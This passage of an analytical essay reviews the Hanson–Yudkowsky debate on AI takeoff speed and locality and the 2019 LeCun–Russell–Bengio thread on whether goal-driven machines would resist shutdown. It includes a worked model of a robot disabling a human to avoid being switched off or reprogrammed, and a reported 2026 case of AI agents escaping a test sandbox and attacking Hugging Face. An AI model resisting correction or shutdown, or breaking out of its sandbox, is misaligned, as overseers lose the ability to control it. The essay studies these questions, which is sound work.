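| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When k is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after a finite time (at t = 1 if k = 2). In practice, a physical limit or a shortage of something would stop the growth before then.

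Yudkowsky's own example was a bond. If an investor spends the interest, it stays the same each year, so total earnings grow in a straight line, y = m·t. If the investor reinvests it, earnings grow exponentially, dy/dt = m·y. He also mentioned dy/dt = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity in finite time, but said he did not mean it literally. He used k too, but for the reactor's multiplication factor. A k just below 1 makes his chain reaction die out, but only slows growth in the earlier equation with k.

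Yudkowsky thought that feedback should make progress either fizzle out or explode. A smooth rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". The toy equation partly supports this, because small differences in k eventually matter enormously. If k is 0.9, 1 or 1.1, ability at t = 1 is about 2.6, 2.7 or 2.9, which would be hard to tell apart in real data. By t = 10, it is 1,024, about 22,000 or infinite. But every k between 0 and 1 gives a smooth rise, so the keyhole is rather wide. Narrowing it requires further assumptions, for example that the improvements run out, as they did for EURISKO, or that ability feeds back through several stages at once. Yudkowsky did assume a chain of stages, but he never showed how narrow it made the keyhole. He said that nobody could really solve such equations to describe a self-improving AI.

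### Hanson's argument from growth and leaks

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks an investor for millions. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the real example of Doug Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968, they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. They had the feedback loop, and they understood where computing was going long before almost anybody else. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather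 than from one group with a few big ideas.

Hanson made the same point about minds in 2010, with a parable about a "city-ularity". Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, and nobody fully understands how that works. If somebody discovered a deep theory of cities, they could build a vastly better city and get rich enough to rule the world. He thought no such theory existed, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he expected the same of minds.

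Hanson based his growth forecast on economic history. Growth had sped up sharply with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans two million years ago, farming ten thousand years ago and industry two hundred years ago. If the next jump followed the same pattern, it would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month.

Hanson thought the benefits of an advance would depend on how easily others could copy it. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy the useful genes. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He expected AI companies to leak information too, so the leading company would get rich without ruling the world.

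Hanson thought that the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, detailed scans of human brains run as software. His post *Emulations Go Foom* describes competing firms that copy emulations in huge numbers to use as workers, which speeds up the whole economy. The first firm to succeed might earn many trillions of dollars, but its rivals would be close behind.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, found a problem with this that did not depend on self-improvement. A firm or government could pick one skilled and loyal person and make a million copies, all starting with the same aims. The copies could keep secrets and act together better than any human cartel. Hanson replied that even twins fight. Shulman answered that the owners could test the copies and regularly restore them from earlier saved versions before their values drifted. The objection is strong because it accepts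 Hanson's scenario and disputes only his claim about leaks.

### Fast, local or both

On 1 December, Yudkowsky defined foom as a fast and local increase in ability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours. He said most critics objected to the speed, but "Robin Hanson objected to the 'local' part." Although he understood Hanson's objection, he spent most of that post and the next day's explaining why progress would be fast.

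Hanson had been asking about locality for some time. In late November, he asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to others, and why an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade. He called this "the key point on which we've been waiting for you to clearly argue". Yudkowsky did not devote a post to it until 3 December.

This was more a postponement than a misreading, since Yudkowsky knew which claim he had not yet answered. But someone who read only the posts on speed would have thought the dispute was about speed. Phil Goetz, who commented on Yudkowsky's posts, complained of a related confusion. He said that he and others kept suggesting that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace, and Yudkowsky kept replying that progress must eventually become much faster. Both claims could be true, because they were about different stages of progress.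 If Goetz reported the exchange fairly, Yudkowsky was answering a different claim from the one they had made.

When Yudkowsky did argue for locality, his case went roughly like this:

1. AIs with different designs cannot easily share what they have learned. Even two copies of the same program that separately see an apple may store the idea in incompatible ways.
2. An improvement to one AI's code will not usually work in another's.
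3. So an AI that improves itself keeps most of the benefit.
4. Even if AIs did share improvements, biological humans could not install them, and would fall behind anyway.

In premises 1 and 2, Yudkowsky answers Hanson directly. In premise 4, he explicitly moves on to a separate issue, one that makes the dispute over locality look less important. If people lose out whether there is one self-improving AI or a thousand trading with each other, Hanson could win the argument about leaks without showing that people are safe. His estimate of less than 1% was for a single AI taking over, not for the danger to humanity from machines in general.

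### Whether Hanson was denying fast growth

The clearest misreading in the debate came in June. Yudkowsky said it would be silly to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or a series of mildly helpful drugs. He thought drugs worth five IQ points each might cut the doubling time to about seven years, while a superintelligence would cut it to much less than a month.

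Hanson replied the same day that his estimate was "unconditional". He was averaging over all the inventions that might come next, and did not think they would all have the same effect. Someone can forecast 15 degrees for tomorrow without knowing whether it will rain, and still think that rain would make a difference. Yudkowsky had answered a claim that Hanson had not made. Hanson added that neither of them had said a full AI would be the next big innovation, so their estimates did not yet obviously conflict.

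Some of the misreading persisted. In his December post on locality, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that everything would happen slowly enough for humans to have plenty of time to react, which he described as "a smooth exponential shifted into a shorter doubling time". Hanson did forecast a shorter doubling time, but not plenty of time to react, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky did warn his readers that "I may well be criticizing a straw misrepresentation", and noted that Hanson had got him wrong as well.

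Hanson's allies made the same mistake. When the book came out, a blogger at Econlib (2013), an economics site, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". "Decentralized" is right, but "gradual" is harder to judge because Hanson did write that minds, like cities, best improve gradually. He meant that progress comes in many small steps. A reader would naturally take the word to mean that progress takes a long time, though many small steps could fit into a month. Hanson's own wording helped cause this shift in meaning. He also helped shift the meaning of "foom" by using it in the title of a post in which no single project took over.

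### Whether the past can test a theory of the future

Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other was using the wrong tools. Hanson relied on the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on real cases over decades, while Yudkowsky used ideas about optimisation that he had largely worked out himself.

In June, Hanson tried to draw a prediction from Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the improving process itself mattered most, the biggest jumps in growth should have followed the start of natural selection and of human culture, with smaller jumps after cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson compared this with history and found the match unconvincing. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

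Yudkowsky protested that he was "being perhaps a bit overinterpreted here" and said he had not been thinking of farming. Hanson then quoted Yudkowsky's statement that after such a change "everything proceeds faster from there", and asked why the next change should speed things up if past ones had not. Hanson had replaced the claim Yudkowsky meant with a more precise one, but Yudkowsky's wording made that easy to do, and Hanson's question was a good one.

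Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of how well a search is working. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food could replace the old kind. There would then be fewer wolves, even though natural selection had found a better design. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to check. Hanson said he hoped there was other data Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to, if he could not connect them to the historical record.

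When they returned to the subject in November, Yudkowsky contrasted "surface" comparisons with an understanding of causes. He thought that Hanson was extrapolating a trend past the point where its causes would change. Hanson replied with a long list of ways to think about a hammer. Its weight matters when you are deciding whether to carry it, and its length and conductivity matter when you are deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. He argued that no feature is deep in itself, only more or less useful for the question at hand. Yudkowsky returned to his distinction in the comments, and Hanson wrote, "Eliezer, have I completely failed to communicate here?"

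Hanson had a point. Yudkowsky treated him as if he were only extrapolating a trend, when he was claiming that a whole field of research applied. Hanson also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky was therefore partly attacking a claim Hanson hadn't made, that the trend was close to a law.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also had a real disagreement about how to test new ideas. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," Hanson wrote in December. He wanted people to test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky answered that very different theories can fit the same past. His example was a model from growth economics in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas can be combined three at a time in 161,700 ways, but the model's predictions use only the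 fact that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well, so the fit does not show that ideas arise by combination.

Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas they had already tested. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This concession is significant because Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be the same sort of event. But it does not show that Yudkowsky's own ideas were any good, since untested theories can fail in a new situation too.

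Yudkowsky thought Hanson had missed the feedback. He said it was a weak response to choose an abstraction that "isn't detailed enough to talk about the putative feedback loop" and then extend the old trends. Hanson thought economists had been studying feedback for years, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why this case was special.

### What the blog made possible

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in writing, so they could quote each other exactly and revise what they had said. This helped them resolve a dispute over one word that could have taken up an evening on stage. In November, Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that would let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's goals and behaviour, not its power, since a very powerful AI might be perfectly kind. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every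 factor on Hanson's list of what makes one competitor pull ahead, and suggested more, many of which Hanson added.

They also checked their paraphrases. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering. In it, an AI wins because it has a faster growth rate than people. Yudkowsky replied that in his argument, the AI's progress is flat below a threshold and explosive above it. If Hanson hadn't asked, he would have gone on to refute an argument about growth rates that Yudkowsky wasn't making.

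Both men were still uncharitable at times. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and compared him to Dr. Strangelove. Shulman protested that Hanson had misread him. He had said that self-interest would not stop a powerful group from abusing others, and he expected most such groups to begin by disarming their rivals, not by killing everyone. Yudkowsky suggested that people called human progress "self-improvement" because it gave them "a nice dose of warm fuzzies". Here he was speculating about their motives instead of arguing against their view, although he gave arguments as well.

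Unlimited space also delayed Yudkowsky's case. He wanted to lay out his premises in order and settle each disagreement before moving on, while Hanson wanted to hear the main argument first and then dispute only the points that mattered to it. After a post about evolution, Hanson suggested that they pause until Yudkowsky was ready to make his case. Yudkowsky worried that starting with the conclusion would encourage both of them to rationalise. A moderator would have made him get to locality sooner, though his argument might have been worse.

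Hanson and Yudkowsky did not settle how many big insights intelligence requires, or how easily AI developers can copy each other's advances. Their disagreement seems to depend on both questions. If intelligence depends on a few powerful ideas that rivals cannot copy, Hanson's reasons for expecting small leads mostly disappear. A single AI would struggle to get far ahead if intelligence instead depends on thousands of ideas that spread easily to rivals, even if the whole field were advancing quickly.

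### From Jane Street to AlphaGo Zero

The two men met for a live debate in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes it as covering the same themes, and the transcript takes up about sixty pages of the book. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, asked the writer Kaj Sotala to summarise the whole dispute. The book also includes that summary and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report in which Yudkowsky re-examined the returns on self-improvement. The report has a separate section on local and distributed explosions, so the question Hanson had pressed in 2008 no longer came second to the question of speed.

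Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and beat earlier versions that had studied human games. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had surpassed the best players without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that a big gain at one game was little evidence about whether one project could get far ahead at everything. The program was good evidence that learning can be very fast once the design is right. But it hardly tested recursive self-improvement, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself.

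### Who predicted better

Nobody can know who was right about the main disagreement until somebody builds a superintelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, instead examines predictions the two men made in passing about things that could happen before then. This is a sensible way to get some evidence, but either man could be wrong about many side issues and still be right about the main one.

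The book contains several predictions of this kind, and neither man looks right about all of them. Yudkowsky looks right about brain emulation and Cyc. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, in perhaps two to six decades, but nobody has emulated a human brain, and language models already write working programs. Hanson also defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon, "because there is no there there".

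Yudkowsky was less accurate about how much AI projects would share. He expected their designs to differ so much that improvements to one would not transfer to others. But most large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. This looks more like the world Hanson expected, in which improvements spread between projects. Yudkowsky could answer that he allowed for some sharing between AIs with the same architecture, but he did not expect one architecture to become so common.

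Other predictions are hard to score. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could build a roughly human-level mind on a desktop computer, maybe even one from 1996. Today's systems use enormous data centres, but that doesn't prove that a cleverer designer would need them. Neither man gave much sign of expecting that progress would come from training large networks on human text. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he did better than Hanson, while admitting that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than his position had suggested.

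A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that 1a3orn had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways that Hanson would not have accepted. Anyone scoring a fifteen-year-old remark must first decide what it predicted, and the person who made it may remember it differently once the outcome is known. Another comment put Hanson's chance of "doom" at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 99%, then pointed out that Yudkowsky would count Hanson's good outcome as doom. Hanson might consider it a success if machines replaced people and spread to the stars, while Yudkowsky might see the loss of everything worth having. If so, the two percentages refer to different events, and the gap between them exaggerates how much the two men disagree about the facts.

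### Self-improvement in 2026

Whether AI is now improving itself depends on the definition of "recursive self-improvement." The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. Self-improvement in that sense began when programmers first used AI to help build better AI. For Yudkowsky, it begins when an AI rewrites its own way of thinking, and he expected the real explosion only once an AI could do AI theory. People who disagree about whether self-improvement has started may therefore be applying different definitions to the same laboratory.

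The share of a company's research that AI does is useful evidence, but it measures how much of the feedback loop is automated, not how strong the feedback is. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go four times as fast, and no faster until AI took over more of the work. To estimate anything like k, a researcher would also have to know whether each gain in ability makes the next gain easier or harder. Field and colleagues found laboratory staff more likely than academics to expect explosive growth, but staff opinions are a poor substitute for that knowledge.

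The attack on Hugging Face in July is relevant to a smaller part of Yudkowsky's story, in which he imagined an AI breaking into other people's computers to get more computing power. Such a break-in no longer sounds far-fetched, but OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to beat a test, and nothing about the incident suggests that it made them more intelligent.

Hanson's objection has to be tested differently, by measuring how long rivals take to match the leader. Speed and locality are connected. If ability doubles every month, a company with a three-month lead is eight times ahead. If it doubles every week, the same lead puts the company about 8,000 times ahead. Leaks that keep an industry roughly level at today's pace might not do so at a much faster one, unless copying speeds up as well. Hanson could reasonably expect it to, since rivals would have AI to help them copy.

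## The Facebook thread on self-preserving machines, 2019

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio argued on Facebook about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, as instrumental convergence implies. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about a different part of the case for concern, how quickly one AI could pull ahead of the rest.

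LeCun started the thread by posting a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI did not go through natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on whether their argument holds, quotes its central step: "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled". On their view, intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set.

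This argument isn't deductively valid, because evolution might be only one of several ways to acquire a survival instinct. A more charitable reading is that LeCun and Zador meant evolution is the only known source. Instrumental convergence is a proposed second source, and LeCun already knew about it. Russell had criticised him in a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, saying that LeCun kept denying that machines would have any self-preservation instinct and that this was "simply and mathematically false". Russell argued that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and added, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms."

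LeCun pasted this passage into the thread and said Russell had called him stupid in it. Russell hadn't used the word, but the two men were not on good terms when the discussion began.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the main comments in order. A reader named Elliot Olds objected first, saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it couldn't make money while off. He had never seen LeCun address this point.

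Russell then described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan for getting the coffee must include pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

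He gave no formula, but the arithmetic is short. Let R be the reward for the coffee, p the chance that the human switches the robot off, and c the penalty for disabling the human. Suppose that pressing the button takes no time and always works. The robot can expect:

- (1 − p)R if it leaves the human alone
- R − c if it disables the human

Disabling the human is better when R − c is greater than (1 − p)R, which simplifies to pR > c. If c is zero, the robot presses the button for any p above zero. With R set at 10, some cases look like this:

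| Chance of being switched off (p) | Penalty (c) | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9.9 | 10 | Disable |
| 1% | 0.05 | 9.9 | 9.95 | Disable |
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 20% | 1 | 8 | 9 | Disable |

The first row is Russell's example. LeCun and Zador could not fault the mathematics, but it didn't impress them because, as the third row shows, a modest penalty fixes the problem. A penalty larger than R fixes it for every value of p. The fourth row shows that a penalty that works in one situation may be too small in another.

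A bigger task makes this worse. Suppose the robot has a thousand cups to fetch, worth 10,000 in total, and would lose all of that value if it were switched off. A penalty of 11, which was always enough for one cup, now fails if p exceeds 0.11%. The penalty also has to cover every way of stopping the human. If the designers penalise pressing the button but forget to penalise locking the door, the robot will lock the door.

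### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun restated Russell's argument correctly, including the step from fetching coffee to self-preservation as a "sub-goal", and then gave five reasons not to worry. Most of them amount to changing a term in the robot's calculation. Zador similarly objected that killing humans is risky for a robot because they would retaliate.

To include retaliation, let q be the chance that an attempt to disable the human backfires and prevents the robot from getting the coffee. Disabling the human is then worthwhile only if (p − q)R > c. If the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off and an attack has a 5% chance of backfiring, the robot should leave the human alone even with no penalty.

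A commenter on the reposted thread pointed out that LeCun's replies resemble existing AI safety research programmes. The last column below is based on that comparison.

| LeCun's reply | Effect on the calculation | Similar safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself | R falls to zero after delivery | AI with limited tasks |
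| Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards | c is high from the start | AI that follows norms |
| People can add new terms to the objective when something goes wrong | People can raise c later | AI that accepts correction |
| Physical limits make even a very intelligent machine vulnerable to attack | q is high | Confining AI |
| A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win | q is high | Using AI to control AI |

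LeCun's first reply is right about a single cup of coffee, but Russell was worried about what the robot does before it delivers the cup. The reply also doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market machine, whose job is never finished.

The replies about physical attack are better than they may sound, because a robot that would probably lose a fight has a good reason not to start one. But this protection depends on people staying strong relative to the machine. If a more capable robot reduces q, its chance of losing, from 5% to 0.1%, disabling the human is again its best choice.

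LeCun developed the point in other comments, which appear in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. He argued that heat and the speed of light limit how much computing fits into a given space, so a smarter machine would have to be larger and use more power, which would make it easier to attack. When someone objected that nobody could predict how such an intelligence would behave, he replied that a virus can't predict our behaviour but can still kill us.

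The comparison shows that a simple specialist can beat something far more intelligent, but not that it "will win every time", as LeCun claimed in his list, since most people survive most viruses. The argument about size also depends on the machine being in one place. Software that has copied itself onto thousands of computers is a much harder target than a robot in a kitchen.

LeCun also said that instrumental sub-goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, and cited orangutans, which are not social and do not try to dominate. In the coffee example he is partly right. The robot gains only pR by disabling the human, which gives it little motive when the human is unlikely to interfere. But the motive grows with the stakes, and even a very weak one is enough for the robot to disable the human if nothing counts against doing so.

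### Four misreadings

LeCun and Russell spent much of the thread addressing different steps of the same argument. Russell defended the inference that a machine with no penalty for disabling people will disable them. LeCun disputed the premise that anyone would leave out the penalty. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. The comparison implies that Russell's inference is correct, since cars without brakes would kill people.

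LeCun gave the clearest example of replacing an opponent's argument with a different one. Russell had written that the dangerous behaviour has "nothing to do with putting in emotions" such as a desire for survival or power, so saying that designers need not put those emotions in did not answer him. LeCun replied that "arguing that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior" missed the point, but Russell had argued nearly the opposite, that the behaviour could arise without any emotions. The rest of LeCun's comment, about adding simple terms to the objective, did answer Russell, so he may just have been copying the form of Russell's sentence as a retort.

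Facebook's layout added to the confusion. LeCun began that comment by saying he couldn't tell whether Russell was addressing him or Zador. Russell had been answering Zador, but LeCun had also made a proposal close to the one Russell called "terrifying", which was to have armed robots protect people from other robots.

Zador argued against a much larger crime than the one Russell described. Russell's robot disables one person who is in its way, while Zador discussed "destroying humanity", a "genocide strategy" and "killing all humans". It's easier to show that genocide is a bad way to get coffee than to show that disabling one person is. Zador's point about retaliation still applies to the smaller case, but his suggestion that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch strengthens Russell's position. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of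 the things he was trying to prevent.

Russell then misread Zador, who had argued that switching off the human would be the optimal solution in hardly any realistic scenario. Russell asked sarcastically whether 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right that his conclusion followed in the model he had defined. But Zador was asking how often the real world resembles that model, not whether Russell's conclusion followed from it.

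Zador replied with a better analogy. If you ask someone for two numbers that add up to 4, they could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely choice. This made his meaning clear, but the analogy is flawed because every pair that adds up to 4 is equally correct, whereas in Russell's model disabling the human scores higher than leaving them alone. A machine that maximises its score will therefore disable the human, however odd that choice looks.

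Russell's older charge, that LeCun didn't understand the argument, was also wrong by 2019. LeCun wrote that he understood it but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people are clever enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". His restatement of the argument supports him. Part of the old quarrel may have come from the word "instinct". LeCun could, without contradicting himself, deny that a robot would have a built-in urge to survive and accept that it would have a reason to stay on until the coffee was ready. According to Dowd, LeCun had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives. Russell took this to mean that robots would have no reason to preserve themselves.

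### Whether people build machines with the wrong goals

The argument improved when others pressed the two men on the disputed premise. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values. She accepted that aligning them was still a research challenge but thought designers would treat it as part of the job. Richard Mallah, another commenter, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

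Russell said that people build such machines "all the time". He mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks, and photo software that minimises its total number of errors. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. A system that counts every mistake equally gives no extra weight to the mistakes that hurt people most, so in the terms of the coffee example, its designers had left out c.

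LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the thread. Russell replied "QED", arguing that this proved his point because the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun called the story "unremarkable", saying that companies change their incentives when bad side effects appear.

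Competent engineers at Facebook had chosen a harmful objective, as Russell said, and they could change it, as LeCun said. But Russell misquoted LeCun as saying that only "extremely stupid" people would give a very powerful machine a bad objective. LeCun was talking about giving a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective and no safeguards. He had said separately that the makers of a superintelligent machine would need a way to correct it, and Facebook had a way to correct its system.

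LeCun overreached as well when he wrote that "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell replied that nobody had designed climate change, and argued that fossil fuel companies pursued profit and resisted attempts to stop them without having been created to threaten humanity. He was answering the claim LeCun had actually made, and LeCun did not defend it. People can dispute whether climate change is an existential threat, and Russell himself wrote "existential or near-existential".

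Russell's solution was to make machines uncertain about what people want. A small change to the coffee example shows why this might work. Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it does harm valued at −50. The human knows which is true and will switch the robot off only if the coffee would do harm. If the robot disables the human and carries on, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it leaves the human in charge, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human prevents the harm.

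This robot has an incentive to keep its off switch working. The incentive weakens if the human often makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows what people want. Bengio liked the approach because the machine would avoid actions that might hurt people. LeCun did not take it up, although it would have suited his view that better design can solve the problem.

### Bengio's summary and LeCun's list

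Partway through the thread, Bengio summarised each side's claims, from the absence of a built-in drive for dominance to the possibility of defensive robots. On one point, Russell had only made a joke about the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, so Bengio said he was inferring what Russell meant. He guessed that Russell thought armed robots might make things worse, because they could have the wrong values too.

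The summary gave the others specific claims to correct. Zador agreed with much of it and accepted that nobody had solved value alignment. LeCun objected to the description of his defensive systems as military and compared them to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. His comparison doesn't remove the worry that the systems could go wrong, but it makes clear that he wasn't proposing an army.

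Bengio was less successful in explaining the remaining disagreement. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not be. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 amounts to nearly eight million expected deaths, so someone could reasonably refuse it. But neither LeCun nor Zador had given that figure. Bengio's suggestion made the dispute sound like one about how much risk to accept, when LeCun and Russell disagreed about how large the risk was.

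LeCun had also suggested that if AI became too clever for people to set its goals, people could build equally powerful AI to do it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another acts as a judge, learning to detect them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the first network finds one kind of output that gets past it and produces nothing else. This is evidence from real systems that a capable learner will exploit a flawed judge, but it doesn't show that LeCun's proposal must fail. Bengio presented it only as a reason for more research.

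Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on:

1. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
2. So people must be able to update a machine's objectives.
3. They must update them whenever bad effects appear.
4. There should be an easy way to train small parts of an objective through interaction, much as people teach children.

He thought they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed objective that people "(somehow)" couldn't modify. This states the crux very well, but he reached it only after dozens of comments about emotions, brakes and stupidity.

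Russell's coffee robot argument applies to the word "somehow". A machine that maximises its present objective has the same kind of reason to prevent people from changing that objective as to prevent them from switching it off. In the calculation, p can stand for the chance that someone will reprogram the robot to make tea. LeCun's second point therefore requires something that, by Russell's argument, a capable machine will resist by default. Bengio came closest to saying this when he warned of systems that could "foil our attempts" to set safe objectives. He also answered LeCun's list, saying that more powerful agents can exploit gaps in the rules more easily and that each gap does more damage, so people have less time to react. Russell did not reply to the list.

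A reader later complained that a Facebook thread is "a terrible format for a public debate". The format did reward sarcasm, and the replies were hard to follow, but Bengio had time to write his summary and the others could correct it in public.

### What they could have debated instead

Alex Turner, a doctoral student, had spent that summer trying to prove when instrumental convergence holds. He later reviewed the thread and called it "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment and the kinds of objectives a machine might have, then asked how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal. If they were worried about what training produces, they should have asked how likely a machine was to learn to seek power.

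A simplified example shows what he meant. Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on and bring about one of three other outcomes. If its objective is equally likely to rank any of the four results highest, staying on is best in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, staying on is best in 99 cases out of 100. A machine that is on has more options, and one of them will usually serve its objective better than being off.

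This makes Russell's inference more general, because it no longer depends on a story about coffee. To dispute it, LeCun could argue that engineers don't choose objectives at random, and that the ones they choose will mostly be among the rare objectives that favour letting people switch the machine off. Turner credited the original article with raising this question. His complaint that nobody in the thread saw the issue is slightly unfair to Zador, who said before and after Russell's joke about arithmetic that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios. That was a claim about probability, though he gave little support for it.

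Turner later criticised his own assumption that a reward is a goal the machine pursues. In training, a reward mostly serves to adjust the machine's internal connections, and the resulting machine may not pursue the reward at all. The agent in the first section that kept going to the coin's old position is an example. A robot trained to fetch coffee might likewise learn only to walk to the kitchen when asked, without ever taking the off switch into account.

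This weakens Russell's example as a prediction about trained machines, because his robot maximises its reward by definition. But it also undermines one of LeCun's main reassurances, that machines would be easier to control than people because engineers could "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". If training leaves a machine with goals that differ from its reward, engineers can rewrite the reward without knowing how that changes the goals.

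Other readers thought the argument was about how to do engineering. One suggested that LeCun expected to build things and fix problems as they came up, while Russell wanted a theory before anyone built something dangerous. The same reader admitted that LeCun's approach had a better record in AI research but feared it might be the wrong one for safety. This reading fits their exchange about Facebook well. Trial and error works well for correcting a system that people can still change, so the choice between the two approaches depends on the crux LeCun identified.

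### Autonomy in 2019 and in 2026

LeCun gave another reason for treating the argument as premature, writing that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent, autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels", a French expression for pointless debate. Russell called this a very weak argument, since one doesn't need to know how a future system will work to see that a better optimiser with a bad objective is a problem.

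LeCun answered that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He said that engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out their task without regard to that objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Researchers had systems that devised new strategies in games and simple simulations, he said, but no good design for one that could do so in the real world. He made the same point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that existing machines were trained "to do one thing".

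LeCun fairly described most AI in 2019, and he was right to distinguish training a system on an objective from building one that pursues it. Russell had blurred that distinction by saying that his argument covered nearly all systems at the time. But LeCun's description no longer fits, because the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came up with new strategies in the real world, whatever was going on inside them.

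LeCun explains such incidents differently. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI. He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. But if the agents were doing what people had asked, they were using means nobody had asked for, as Russell's coffee robot does. LeCun's account also conflicts with his reassurance about engineers in 2019, when he said nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In 2026 he said that leading companies had designed theirs horribly. In the same interview, he said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and suffer from "paranoia". Those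 remarks alone would not answer Russell, but LeCun also made the point about sandboxes.

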